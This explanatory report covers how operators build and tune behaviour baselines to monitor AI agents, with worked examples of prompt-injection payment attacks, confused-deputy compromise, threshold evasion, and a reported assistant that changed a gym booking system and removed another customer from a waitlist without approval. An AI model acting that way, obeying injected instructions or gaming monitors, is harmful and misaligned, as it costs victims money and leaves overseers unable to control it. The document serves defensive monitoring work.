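# Setting and monitoring expected-behaviour profiles for autonomous AI agents

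## What an expected-behaviour profile contains

An expected-behaviour profile describes which tools an AI agent normally calls, in what order, how often and on what data. A monitoring system compares the agent's live activity with the profile and raises an alert when the difference passes a set threshold. The method is older than AI agents; security teams have long used it to profile users of computer networks, and banks to profile customers' accounts.

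Agents are a harder case because one agent may have a mailbox, a database login and permission to make payments, and may use all of them within seconds while no one is watching. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries advised operators to monitor running agents with "rules or behavioural baselines" (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*).

### Agents and the records they leave

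An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. The model only produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests to outside programs such as a mail client, a database or a payment service. The software around the model carries out each call and feeds the result back, and the model then produces either another call or a final answer. *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for agents, treats the agent as a function from the interaction history to the next action. Anything in that history can therefore change the next action, including text that a stranger wrote. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the agent reads to redirect it from its task.

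In an invented example, a company runs an invoice agent that reads incoming mail, looks up suppliers in a database and posts payments. The agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one run on one task, from request to finish. Sessions average 6 tool calls, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2, so most contain between 2 and 10.

The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls, their arguments and their results. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as τ = (u, c₁, …, cₙ), where u is the user's prompt and each call c consists of a tool name, a set of arguments and a returned value. Sequeira and colleagues also log where each argument's value came from, and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. In the invoice agent's trace, this would show whether an account number came from the supplier database or from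 an email. But the agent reports these origins itself, and Sequeira and colleagues do not fully trust the reports on their own. Terms also vary between products. Honeycomb, a monitoring vendor, uses a session identifier to group several traces from one conversation, so counts of "traces" from different systems may not match.

How much the trace contains depends on where the operator records it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) lists three places:

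- A hook inside the program that runs the agent captures each call together with the agent's identity, but the operator needs a separate adapter for every framework.
- A relay between the model's host and the tool server works with any framework and captures calls and results as structured messages. Reasoning that never turns into a call escapes it.
- A proxy on the line to the model's provider has to rebuild the structure from raw traffic, and without further context it cannot attribute an action to one agent among several in the same process.

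A complete list of tool calls can still omit some of what an agent did. If the agent runs a helper script, the trace may record that the script ran but not which files the script opened. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore observes activity from outside the agent's process.

### Three ways to judge a session

Anomaly detection compares activity with a description of normal behaviour, while misuse detection looks for patterns that belong to known attacks. *Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2001 guide from the US standards institute NIST, which has since replaced it, compares the two methods. Misuse detectors raise few false alarms and can often identify the attack, but they find only attacks that have already been described, and many miss small variants of those. Anomaly detectors can catch new attacks, but they assume that attacks look different from legitimate activity, and they raise many false alarms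 because ordinary behaviour varies a great deal.

For the invoice agent, a misuse rule might flag any email that contains a stock phrase for overriding instructions. An attacker could evade this rule by rewording the phrase. An anomaly detector would check the agent's later actions instead of the email's wording. Sequeira and colleagues describe an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. The agent's tools permit this sequence, but it is not typical, and it may mean that an attacker wanted to steal a copy of the message without leaving a trace.

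Many anomalies involve no attacker. *TrajAD* (2026) lists invented tool parameters, endless loops and redundant steps among the common ones. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo this. The request was harmless, but the way the assistant carried it out caused harm. Recording whose bookings the assistant changed would have given a profile something to flag, even if the list of tools it used looked normal.

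The third method is to have a language model read the activity and judge it. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, includes a simple version. It sends each message and tool call separately to a small model, GPT-5 Nano, which returns a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. By default, the system blocks any action that scores 0.5 or above. This judge is quick to set up because it needs no history of normal behaviour. But it is given only the current action, so it cannot detect that a payment is the fortieth in an hour, or that no supplier lookup came before it. Its prompt also lists blocking criteria for each type of attack, which makes it fairly close to misuse detection, though a language model can apply the criteria more flexibly than fixed rules can.

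Other monitors examine the whole sequence of actions. ChainWatch, one of those reviewed in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), uses a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of movement between unobserved stages) to match tool calls to six stages of an attack. Monitors can also combine methods, as Agent-Sentry does. It runs each action through a classifier trained on past traces, then checks sensitive values against a list of allowed ones, and uses a language model only for cases that remain unclear.

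### Learned and declared profiles

Operators can estimate a profile from the agent's past activity (a learned profile) or write it in advance from the agent's purpose and permissions (a declared profile).

A learned profile needs a baseline window, a stretch of past activity long enough to be representative and clean enough to trust. For computer networks, NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007) gives this training period as days, sometimes weeks. The guide also describes several problems. A monthly maintenance job may fall outside the window and then set off an alert the next time it runs. The invoice agent's year-end run would do the same. If an attacker was already active during the window, the system learns to treat the attack as normal. A static profile goes out of date, but one that updates constantly can also learn to treat an attack as normal if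 the attack grows slowly enough. Analysts also find it hard to tell why a given alert fired.

A declared profile needs no history, so it can protect an agent from its first session. It needs an author who understands the job. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a written behaviour contract with five parts, b = (C, I, A, V, G):

- C, the context: the caller's authority, the state of the session and the evidence the agent must have.
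- I, the input: the request or event that starts the work.
- A, the acceptable outcomes.
- V, the verdict: a procedure for grading a trace against the contract.
- G, the operating limits, which a company can keep in a separate, separately versioned document when they change faster than the behaviour.

The contract accepts any result in a class of valid outcomes, including a refusal or a handover to a person, and does not prescribe a fixed sequence of calls. This matters because, as the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance notes, an agent may act differently on identical prompts because of randomness in the model or changes in the agent's surroundings. For the invoice agent, A might be "pay, decline, or pass to a clerk", and G might cap the payment the agent can post without approval.

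Companies do not have to write every rule by hand. *Sapien* (2026) has a language model generate a policy for each task from the user's prompt and the tool documentation before the agent begins work. Its enforcer then checks every proposed call and returns any denial to the agent so the agent can correct itself. Other systems use special policy languages. *TraceGrant* (2026) describes Progent, which expresses fine-grained permissions, and AgentSpec, which marks actions as allowed, prohibited or allowed under conditions. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a reference model in July 2026 under which a system checks an agent's identity, delegated authority and risk thresholds before an action runs.

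All of these can leave out a rule that matters. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for such policies, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from the policy. It also says the application must correctly establish beforehand what each tool does, which sources to trust, which lookups are reliable and how approvals are given. Monitors also miss harmful behaviour that follows the rules. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* describes this limit in vendor-written models of how a network protocol should work, an older technique similar to the declared profile. Such a model can catch a command that a user issues before logging in, but not a flood of individually permitted commands that brings a server down.

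Sequeira and colleagues argue that hand-written policies do not scale, because each agent needs its own, and that policies drafted by a language model still need manual edits. They are promoting a learned system, but they are right about the manual work involved. A learned system still requires someone to choose which period of the agent's history it learns from and to confirm that the behaviour in that period was acceptable. Their approach also depends on the agent having a specific job, so they exclude general-purpose assistants, whose past requests are a poor guide to future ones.

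Some harmful actions can fit both kinds of profile. Suppose a fraudster takes over a supplier's mailbox and asks the invoice agent to record new bank details. If the agent has permission to change bank details and does so several times a week, the declared profile allows the session and the learned profile contains many like it. The remedy is to telephone the supplier to confirm the change, which is a check outside both profiles.

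### The signals a profile can hold

Most profiles draw on some of the following signals. The entries for the invoice agent are illustrative.

| Signal | Ordinary for the invoice agent | A departure |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Mail reader, supplier lookup, payment posting | A file-sharing tool |
| Order of calls | Read, look up, pay | A payment with no lookup before it |
| Rate | About 6 calls a session | 30 calls in one session |
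| Data touched | Invoices and supplier records | Payroll records |
| Destinations | Accounts in the supplier database | An account number found only in an email |
| Cost | A steady model bill per invoice | Ten times the usual bill for one invoice |
| Hours | Activity follows incoming mail, day or night | Payments when no invoice has arrived |
| Delegation | None | A sub-agent with payment rights |

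A single signal is often ambiguous. A burst of calls may come from an attack meant to consume computing resources, or from an invoice with many line items. The order of calls adds information that a list of tools lacks, because a sequence can be illegitimate even when each call in it is legitimate.

Destinations and data are harder to record than they look because a tool may do more than its description states. *ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's declared behaviour with its observed effects and reports mismatches such as undeclared network traffic, unexpected access to sensitive data or silent changes to stored state. Delegation is similarly hard to record, since some agents can start sub-agents and the operator cannot always see the resulting chain of work. A profile that covers only the parent agent therefore describes a smaller share of the activity as more work is delegated.

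### Why valid credentials do not settle the question

A password or key establishes which account is acting, but not whether the account's owner would expect the action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and, through it, uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. No alert fires, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every step. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them.

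The problem is familiar from human accounts. IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?* says that abusing valid accounts is the most common way criminals break into networks, citing the company's own threat index. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) tools, which the research firm Gartner first defined as a class in 2015, build a baseline of normal activity and flag departures from it. The "entities" are nonhuman, and Microsoft lists servers, applications, databases and connected devices. An industry glossary, NHIMG's *User and Entity Behavior Analytics*, now adds agents. It also stresses that UEBA is neither identity proofing nor access control, and does not decide whether a secret is valid.

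Several cues that help detect suspicious behaviour in people are of little use for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security executive at the vendor Exabeam, notes that activity at 3 a.m. may be a warning sign in an employee's account but means nothing in an agent's. High volume is equally uninformative, since an agent may legitimately contact dozens of services within seconds, and typing speed does not apply because an agent has no keyboard. The piece proposes asking whether behaviour is unusual for that specific agent, based on the applications it uses, the interfaces it calls, the data it retrieves or changes, the business processes it supports and the privileges it normally exercises. For example, a finance agent that ordinarily works in the accounting system is worth checking if it appears in the personnel system.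 Exabeam has a commercial interest in the subject and the piece offers no measurements, but the argument about cues holds without them.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Every monitor makes two kinds of mistake. It raises alerts on harmless sessions (false positives) and stays silent on harmful ones (false negatives). Four terms describe how often:

- Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are harmful.
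- Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful sessions that raise an alert.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that raise an alert.
- Precision is the share of alerts that concern harmful sessions.

Suppose that 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 sessions on one day are harmful, and that the monitor raises 59 alerts, 9 of them on harmful sessions. Prevalence is 0.1% and recall is 90%. The other 50 alerts fall on the 9,990 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Precision is 9 out of 59, or about 15%, so an analyst who opens an alert will usually find nothing wrong. A vendor who quotes only recall leaves out the time analysts spend on these false alerts. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* says that many organisations knowingly accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, which means they spend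 more time telling the two apart.

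## How operators are advised to build a profile, and how many manage it

Published instructions for building a learned profile have nearly the same steps. The operator decides whose behaviour to profile, picks metrics, observes for some weeks, works out the normal range of each metric, sets alert levels, decides who receives which alert, and updates the profile as the agent changes. The instructions recommend different numbers and give few reasons for them.

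Three designs show the range of approaches. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sets out a general procedure in *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* and has separate pages on costs and security. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for companies to record what agents do and exchange baselines. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that does most of the work for the customer but is so far available only in private preview.

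Sharif's proposal has much less standing than its format suggests. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Raza Sharif of CyberSecAI Ltd is the only author. The draft relies on other drafts of his for agent identity, event signing and audit logs. He posted the first version in April 2026 and a second on 26 August, with new dates and a new contact address but the same method. Two appendices are still placeholders, including one meant to define a standard form for baseline records, which companies would need before they could reliably exchange them.

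| Step | AWS | Sharif | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Each agent | Each agent, plus a peer group | Each session of an enrolled agent |
| Observation | 2 to 4 weeks | 24 hours and 90 days | Not stated |
| Alert level | 2 and 3 standard deviations, for cost metrics | A score from 0 to 1; the operator chooses the weights and the cut-off | The customer chooses a severity and a probability |
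| Routing | Separate queues for performance, behaviour and security | Each rule carries a recommended action | Google's security console |
| Refresh | Weekly, or monthly for stable agents | A rolling day, checked against the 90-day record | Not stated |

### Choosing the unit and the metrics

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent. A coding agent and an agent that answers questions from a document store behave so differently that a shared threshold either raises false alarms or misses real problems. Sharif adds a second comparison, with a peer group of agents that have the same role.

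Profiles of other units, such as a single employee or the whole organisation, catch other problems. If one employee has the invoice agent look up every supplier's bank details, a few at a time over a day, the lookups hardly register among 10,000 sessions but stand out in a profile of that employee. An organisation-wide total may reveal a rise in spending spread over fifty agents, each of which is still within its own range.

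Building a profile assumes that the operator knows which actions were the agent's. Most organisations cannot clearly tell, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More than two thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human actions*. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* gives the share as 68% and says the vendor Aembit commissioned the survey. In the same survey, 52% said agents at least sometimes inherit access intended for people or other systems. If the invoice agent works under a clerk's login, its 60,000 tool calls a day will far outnumber the clerk's few hundred actions, and nobody will be able to profile the clerk.

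AWS considers speed and error rates necessary but insufficient metrics. It suggests also tracking how many rounds of reasoning a task takes, how often the agent picks each tool, how often it hands work to a person, how many tasks it completes and how confident it reports being. The confidence score is probably the weakest of these, since an agent redirected by a prompt injection may report as much confidence as before. On its security page, AWS gives more specific examples, such as counting outgoing emails and retrievals across customer accounts for a support agent, commits and commands for a coding agent, and queries and table joins for a data-analysis agent.

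Sharif prescribes a minimum record for every agent: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the number of distinct tools, computing cost per task, the concentration of payments among recipients, peer-group membership and, where relevant, the working schedule. Google's customers make fewer choices because the service comes with detectors for tool misuse, abuse of privileges, cascading failures and agents that abandon their role, all from a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses. It also detects runaway use of computing resources.

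### Observing the agent and computing its ordinary range

AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* tells operators to collect two to four weeks of data before setting any threshold. It warns that detectors with less history raise so many false positives that staff lose confidence in the whole system.

In that time the invoice agent would produce between 140,000 and 280,000 sessions, far more than needed to estimate an average. An agent with 20 sessions a day would produce between 280 and 560, a small sample for measuring rare behaviour. The rule ensures that the sample includes every weekday at least twice, but it doesn't guarantee any particular number of sessions. Even four weeks can fall between two month-ends, when many suppliers send their invoices. Sharif's 90-day record would include at least two month-ends.

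The operator then computes a distribution for each metric. For the rate of events, Sharif asks for the mean, the standard deviation and the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The percentiles are useful because counts of tool calls are often lopsided, with many short sessions and a few very long ones, and the mean and standard deviation describe such counts poorly. AWS leaves the calculation to its monitoring product, CloudWatch, which learns an expected range for each metric and adjusts it for seasonal patterns and trends.

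A chart of hourly averages can miss an abnormal session that a chart of individual sessions would catch. Suppose the invoice agent's sessions are independent and arrive evenly, at about 417 an hour. If the mean is 6 calls per session and the standard deviation is 2, the hourly average has a standard deviation of 2/√417, or about 0.1. A band of three standard deviations around the mean runs from 5.7 to 6.3. One hijacked session with 40 calls raises that hour's average by only 34/417, or 0.08, so no alert fires. On a chart of individual sessions, the same 40 calls are 17 standard deviations above the mean.

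The hourly average helps an operator detect small shifts across many sessions. If a faulty update adds half a call to the typical session, the average rises by five of its standard deviations, while hardly any single session looks odd. To catch unusual single sessions as well, the operator also needs a chart of individual sessions.

### Setting alert levels

For cost metrics, such as the number of tokens (units of text) a model processes per session or the number of tool calls, AWS recommends a warning at 2 standard deviations from the expected value and a critical alert at 3. For the invoice agent, that means a warning above 10 calls per session and a critical alert above 12. At 10,000 sessions a day, even a small share beyond those limits produces many false alarms. AWS gives no such thresholds for behavioural metrics like tool choice.

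The same page lists starting thresholds for several failures: 5 times the session average for a spike in tokens from a reasoning loop, 3 times the baseline rate for a "storm" of tool calls, a doubling within an hour for stored memory, and twice the historical average for the cost of a multi-agent workflow. These multiples don't account for how much an agent's behaviour varies. If the operator measures the rate in calls per session, a storm starts at 18 calls for the invoice agent, which is 6 standard deviations above the mean and well above the threshold for a critical alert. For an agent with the same average but a standard deviation of 5, the critical alert starts at 21 calls, so the storm alert fires first. An operator who adopts both rules should check which alert fires first for each agent.

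Sharif combines four measures into one deviation score for each event: the rate of events, the mix of event types, the likelihood of the chosen tool, and agreement with the peer group. A score of 0 means behaviour identical to the baseline, and 1 means the largest deviation seen during the baseline window. One strange but harmless event in that window sets the top of the scale too high, so later anomalies score lower than they should. The scale also stops at 1, so an event far worse than any in the window scores no higher than one that matches the window's largest deviation. Sharif leaves the weights to the operator, who must disclose them to whoever receives the alerts.

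He also recommends some randomness in the thresholds, because an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise work out where they are and stay below them. That makes sense against an attacker who probes the system, but it makes alerts harder to explain, since the same behaviour may raise an alert one day and not the next.

### Sending alerts to the right people

AWS sorts anomalies into three queues. Performance anomalies start an automated investigation, behavioural anomalies go to a person for review, and security anomalies are escalated immediately. It warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads staff to ignore the real ones. According to the cost page, problems tied to a particular agent go to its developers, and problems in the underlying infrastructure go to the operations team.

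Alerts are hard to route because a person or a rule has to assign each one to a queue before anyone knows its cause. If a hijacked invoice agent makes 40 payments in a session, the first sign may be a cost spike, and that alert would go to the developers with a note about token use. AWS partly addresses this by collecting security findings and anomaly alarms in one console, where an investigator can compare them. Any alert that involves a payment or a change of bank details should probably go to the security queue as well, whatever metric triggered it.

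For the most serious alerts, AWS recommends automatic containment in a fixed order. The system first saves the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations to preserve evidence. It then revokes the agent's credentials, because someone could restart an agent that was only stopped with the same identity and permissions. Finally, it signals dependent workflows to switch to a fallback. Restoring the agent requires approval from more than one person, and AWS advises testing the whole procedure every quarter.

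Sharif goes further by having a registry publish a signed notice withdrawing an agent's identity once an operator confirms that it has misbehaved. The withdrawal extends to every sub-agent the agent created, so it can't continue misbehaving through them. This also makes a false alarm more damaging, because one mistaken withdrawal can halt a whole tree of agents.

### Keeping the profile current

A static profile goes out of date, so AWS recommends rolling updates, weekly for an agent its developers are still changing and monthly or less often for a stable one. It also recommends marking configuration and model changes on the same dashboards as the anomalies, so that an analyst can see whether a shift in behaviour began with a release.

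Weekly updates can also hide the gradual trends that AWS wants baselines to catch, such as a slowly rising rate of handovers to staff, by making them part of the baseline. Sharif addresses this by comparing a 24-hour baseline, which reacts quickly, with a 90-day baseline, which changes slowly. A wide gap between the two is itself grounds for an alert. He also requires a signed event whenever someone deploys code, updates a dependency or changes the model. A sudden shift raises an alert if no such event came before it. If one did, it offers a possible explanation.

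### A payment attack, worked through

Sharif illustrates the scoring with an online-shopping agent. In its baseline, 95% of payments go through Stripe, a card processor, 90% are in US dollars, and typical amounts are around $40. The agent generates 8 events a minute in business hours, and 40% of them are payments. An attacker then uses prompt injection to make it send $5,000 at a time to a new recipient through x402, a different payment system. The agent generates 15 such events in 30 seconds.

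Sharif lists the signals in order:

1. The payment system is one the agent uses 5% of the time, which raises the event's score.
2. The recipient is new, and payments become more concentrated.
3. Fifteen events in 30 seconds is a rate of 30 a minute, nearly four times the baseline.
4. Payments make up 100% of the burst, against the usual 40%.
5. The combined score passes the alert level, and the system issues a "high" severity alert with a recommendation to suspend the agent.

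The first signal is weak by itself. At 8 events a minute, the agent makes about 3.2 payments a minute. An alert on the payment system alone would go off for 5% of those, or nearly 10 times an hour.

For the second, Sharif proposes the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each recipient's share of payments. If the agent has made 100 payments to 100 different recipients, the index is 100 × 0.01², or 0.01. After 15 more payments to one new recipient, it is (100 × 1² + 15²)/115², or about 0.025. The index more than doubles over the 15 payments, but barely changes after the first.

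The attack is easy to catch because it triggers several signals at once. A single $5,000 payment through Stripe would trigger only the new-recipient signal, and a shopping agent presumably meets new recipients often. The payment's size, 125 times the usual, would expose it, but none of Sharif's five steps uses the amount, and his minimum baseline record has no field for it, though operators may add one. He also gives no weights or alert level, so nobody can calculate which of the fifteen transactions would set off the alert. If all of them were payments and all went through, the loss would be $75,000.

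### Google's layered screening

Google's service works in stages because running a language model over every session is expensive. Cheaper statistical filters check all the traffic first and pass on only the unusual sessions. A language model then judges those sessions in context and writes a verdict with an explanation. If necessary, a third stage examines the individual tool calls and their arguments.

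Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time from a different starting point, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. There is no error or explicit breach of policy, but the filter flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the model classifies the pattern as systematic scraping. The service reports resource exhaustion with critical severity and 95% probability, and suggests limiting that user's access to the tool.

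The trace may not contain the facts needed to tell whether this is an attack, since an employee preparing a stocktake would produce the same calls. One suggested remedy, an authorisation check on bulk access, would settle the question better than a probability can.

The staged design also limits recall. If the filter forwards 60% of harmful sessions to the model and the model recognises 90% of those, the service catches 54%. Even a perfect model would catch only 60%. The filter misses sessions that look statistically ordinary, which would probably include a single change of bank details after a fraudulent email.

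The analysis runs outside the agent's own process, so it does not slow the agent down, but the agent may already have posted a payment by the time the verdict arrives. Help Net Security notes that customers can write code that checks each finding against chosen severity and probability levels and then blocks later tool calls. Google is also working on detectors that customers could define in plain language and check against past traffic.

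Google Cloud's monitoring service supports only agents built with Google's own development kit and running on its own platform. Their logs must be stored in the United States and include the full text of prompts and responses. For the invoice agent, that means keeping suppliers' letters and bank details in the monitoring records. The "monitored" label can also mislead, because Google applies it as soon as it discovers an eligible agent but analyses nothing until the customer switches the service on for that agent.

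### Agents with no history

A new agent can read mail and make payments from its first day, but it has no past behaviour to compare with. Engineers call this a cold start, and it means operators need another basis for the agent's first profile. AWS expects false positives from detectors without enough history, and Google Cloud cannot enrol an agent that has produced no telemetry.

Repeated test runs are the most direct substitute. Before release, the operator has the agent process a few hundred sample invoices, several times each because the model's output varies, and computes provisional ranges from the traces. This gives stable averages quickly but can miss rare behaviour. A harmless quirk that occurs in 1% of sessions has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of never appearing in 300 independent runs. So even if a quirk is absent from all 300, it could plausibly occur in as many as 1% of live sessions,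 which for the invoice agent would be 100 sessions a day.

This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble live work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that agents weaken the assumptions behind them. Variation between runs behaves differently along a chain of steps, because each output becomes the next input. An agent that stores memories also changes from one week to the next, even if nobody modifies it. Richard and colleagues still think that testers can support a claim about how much an agent varies between runs, provided the methods mature, but they want that evidence to have an expiry date.

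Peer groups offer a second source of data. A company that already runs nine invoice agents can judge the tenth by the others. In Sharif's design, a recognised authority signs the list of members so that nobody can place an agent in a more permissive group to escape detection. An agent that moves to a new host can also bring its baseline. Neither method helps with the first agent of its kind, and two agents with the same job title may handle very different volumes of work.

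A declared profile can also fill the gap, because it needs no history. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Brian Golumbeck of the security firm Optiv argues that an agent has a defined scope, and that the operator should stop it when it tries to leave that scope or have someone decide whether to permit the action. However, a scope usually defines which tools and data the agent may use, with much less detail about how often or in what order.

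These substitutes cover different gaps, so a sensible operator would start with a declared profile for tools, data and payment limits, take provisional rates from test runs or peers, and replace them with rates measured from live data after a few weeks.

An agent that exists for one job never gets past the cold start, because it will never have two to four weeks of history. Only a profile of its whole class can describe what is normal for it. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* gives an example from a software company's security chief, in which AI activity on a virtual machine lasted 30 seconds. The security team could see the network traffic but might struggle to tell which agent had produced it.

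### How many security teams say they manage it

The most direct figures on how many organisations have working baselines for agents come from Abnormal AI's *2026 State of Behavioral Security Report*, which, according to IT Brew, surveyed 525 cyber security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal has a stake in the answers because it sells behavioural monitoring. Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI brings governance, cloud security, and threat investigation into one suite* (2026) describes a new Abnormal product that watches agents for unexpected or risky activity.

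In the survey, 46% of respondents said they were "not at all effective" at establishing normal behaviour for AI agents, according to the press release reproduced in NewsBreak's *New Research from Abnormal AI*. Help Net Security reports that about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. That leaves only about one in seven in the middle of the scale, which is odd because organisations presumably develop this skill gradually. Some respondents may have been describing the tools they had bought, and others the results they were getting.

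Other survey answers are hard to reconcile. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents called behavioural baselining mostly or comprehensively operational in their organisation, while 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. The 87% may include older uses of baselining, since Help Net Security reports that 76.2% keep baselines for user sign-ins but only about half do so for agents. Yet about 72% also said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people, although fewer respondents have baselines for non-human accounts.

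Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to doing more. Just over half said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and repair an anomaly of any kind after detecting it. The invoice agent would run about 1,700 more sessions in four hours, which is a good argument for automatic containment. Over the next two years, 43% would invest more in monitoring agents than in any other area of monitoring.

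Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal, told IT Brew that companies struggle because they lack an inventory of their agents and clear rules for governing them. She advises companies to find all their agents first, then give each one an owner, who should define its normal behaviour. Her advice is sound even if the survey is unreliable, because an operator cannot profile an agent that nobody has listed.

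Two other vendors report similar difficulties. Salt Security surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and ITPro reports that only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, while 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved in production. Rubrik surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 23% claimed full visibility of the agents in their environments. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that Rubrik thought this figure was probably too high.

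That doubt applies to all of these surveys. They are decent evidence that many security teams feel unprepared, but weak evidence of how well the prepared ones are doing. If Abnormal's 525 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error on the 46% would be about four percentage points, but unreliable answers are a bigger problem than sampling error. A respondent who says that a baseline works has usually not tested it against known attacks, and an organisation cannot report an attack it did not notice. The surveys also omit false-positive rates, recall and the length of baseline windows.

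### What evidence supports the recommended numbers

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a US government study with no product to sell. The researchers held three workshops for NIST in April and May 2025, attended by 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 participants from industry, universities and elsewhere. They give the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, starting from 23 and following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings.

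Rao and colleagues list setting performance baselines and thresholds as an area that practitioners have explored too little. Participants wanted agreed levels of deviation that would trigger a review or a correction. How often to monitor was an open question, and one participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others did not know what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. According to the literature, thresholds are also hard to check because, after deployment, the correct answers needed to judge a system often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

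The method is better suited to identifying problems than to measuring how common they are. The organisers did not record the sessions, relying instead on notes, chat logs and shared documents, and they did not ask what share of organisations had a baseline. They studied AI systems in general, with agents as one case. Their literature search ended in June 2025, too early to include Sharif's draft.

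Sharif's draft and the AWS and Google pages give no measurements to support the figures they recommend. AWS cites none for its advice to use two to four weeks of data or for its weekly and monthly refreshes. Its levels of 2 and 3 standard deviations are a statistical convention, and it reports no false-alarm counts for them on agents. Its multiples of 2, 3 and 5, which it calls "reasonable initial thresholds", are guesses. Sharif recommends periods of 24 hours and 90 days without data or argument for those lengths. Google's example includes a figure of 95% but no record of how often such findings turn out to be right. AWS does give reasons for its broader advice, such as waiting for enough history and keeping a baseline for each agent, and those reasons are persuasive even without figures.

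An operator can supply part of the missing evidence from its own logs. It can build one baseline from two weeks of past sessions and another from four weeks, run both on a later week that staff have checked, and count the alerts. This gives a false-positive rate for that particular agent, which none of the published figures provide. The operator can't estimate recall this way unless it also adds simulated attacks, because an ordinary week of logs contains few or no real ones.

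## Where to set the alert threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful sessions but also raises more false alerts. How many false alerts an operator can tolerate depends mainly on how rare harmful sessions are.

### Why rare harm calls for a very low false-positive rate

Three of the rates defined earlier determine precision:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

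Suppose again that 10 of the invoice agent's 10,000 daily sessions are harmful. With a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises about 9 true alerts and 100 false ones, so precision is about 8%.

Half the alerts are true when the two terms in the denominator are equal. That requires a false-positive rate of 0.0009/0.999, or about 0.09%, which is 9 false alerts a day. Improving recall helps much less than reducing false positives. If the monitor caught all 10 harmful sessions with a 1% false-positive rate, precision would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% with recall unchanged would raise precision to 47%.

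Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. He imagined a small network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting 10 records, so that 2 in 100,000 records involve an intrusion. Even if the detector flags all of those records, a third of its alarms are false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and 98% are false at 1 in 1,000. In an earlier version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he doubted that even detectors of known attacks could achieve a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and still catch half the intrusions. Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still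 had no clear understanding of what counts as a low rate.

Nobody has established how much precision analysts need, either. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most operators lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its signals are false. By that standard, even 0.09% is too high for the invoice agent.

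Prevalence is also a guess, because it includes attacks that nobody has noticed. If the invoice agent has 1 harmful session a day instead of 10, the same 0.09% false-positive rate gives a precision of only 9%. An operator can measure the false-positive rate from checked sessions, so it makes sense to set the threshold by that rate and treat any precision figure as an estimate.

### Standard deviations and quantiles

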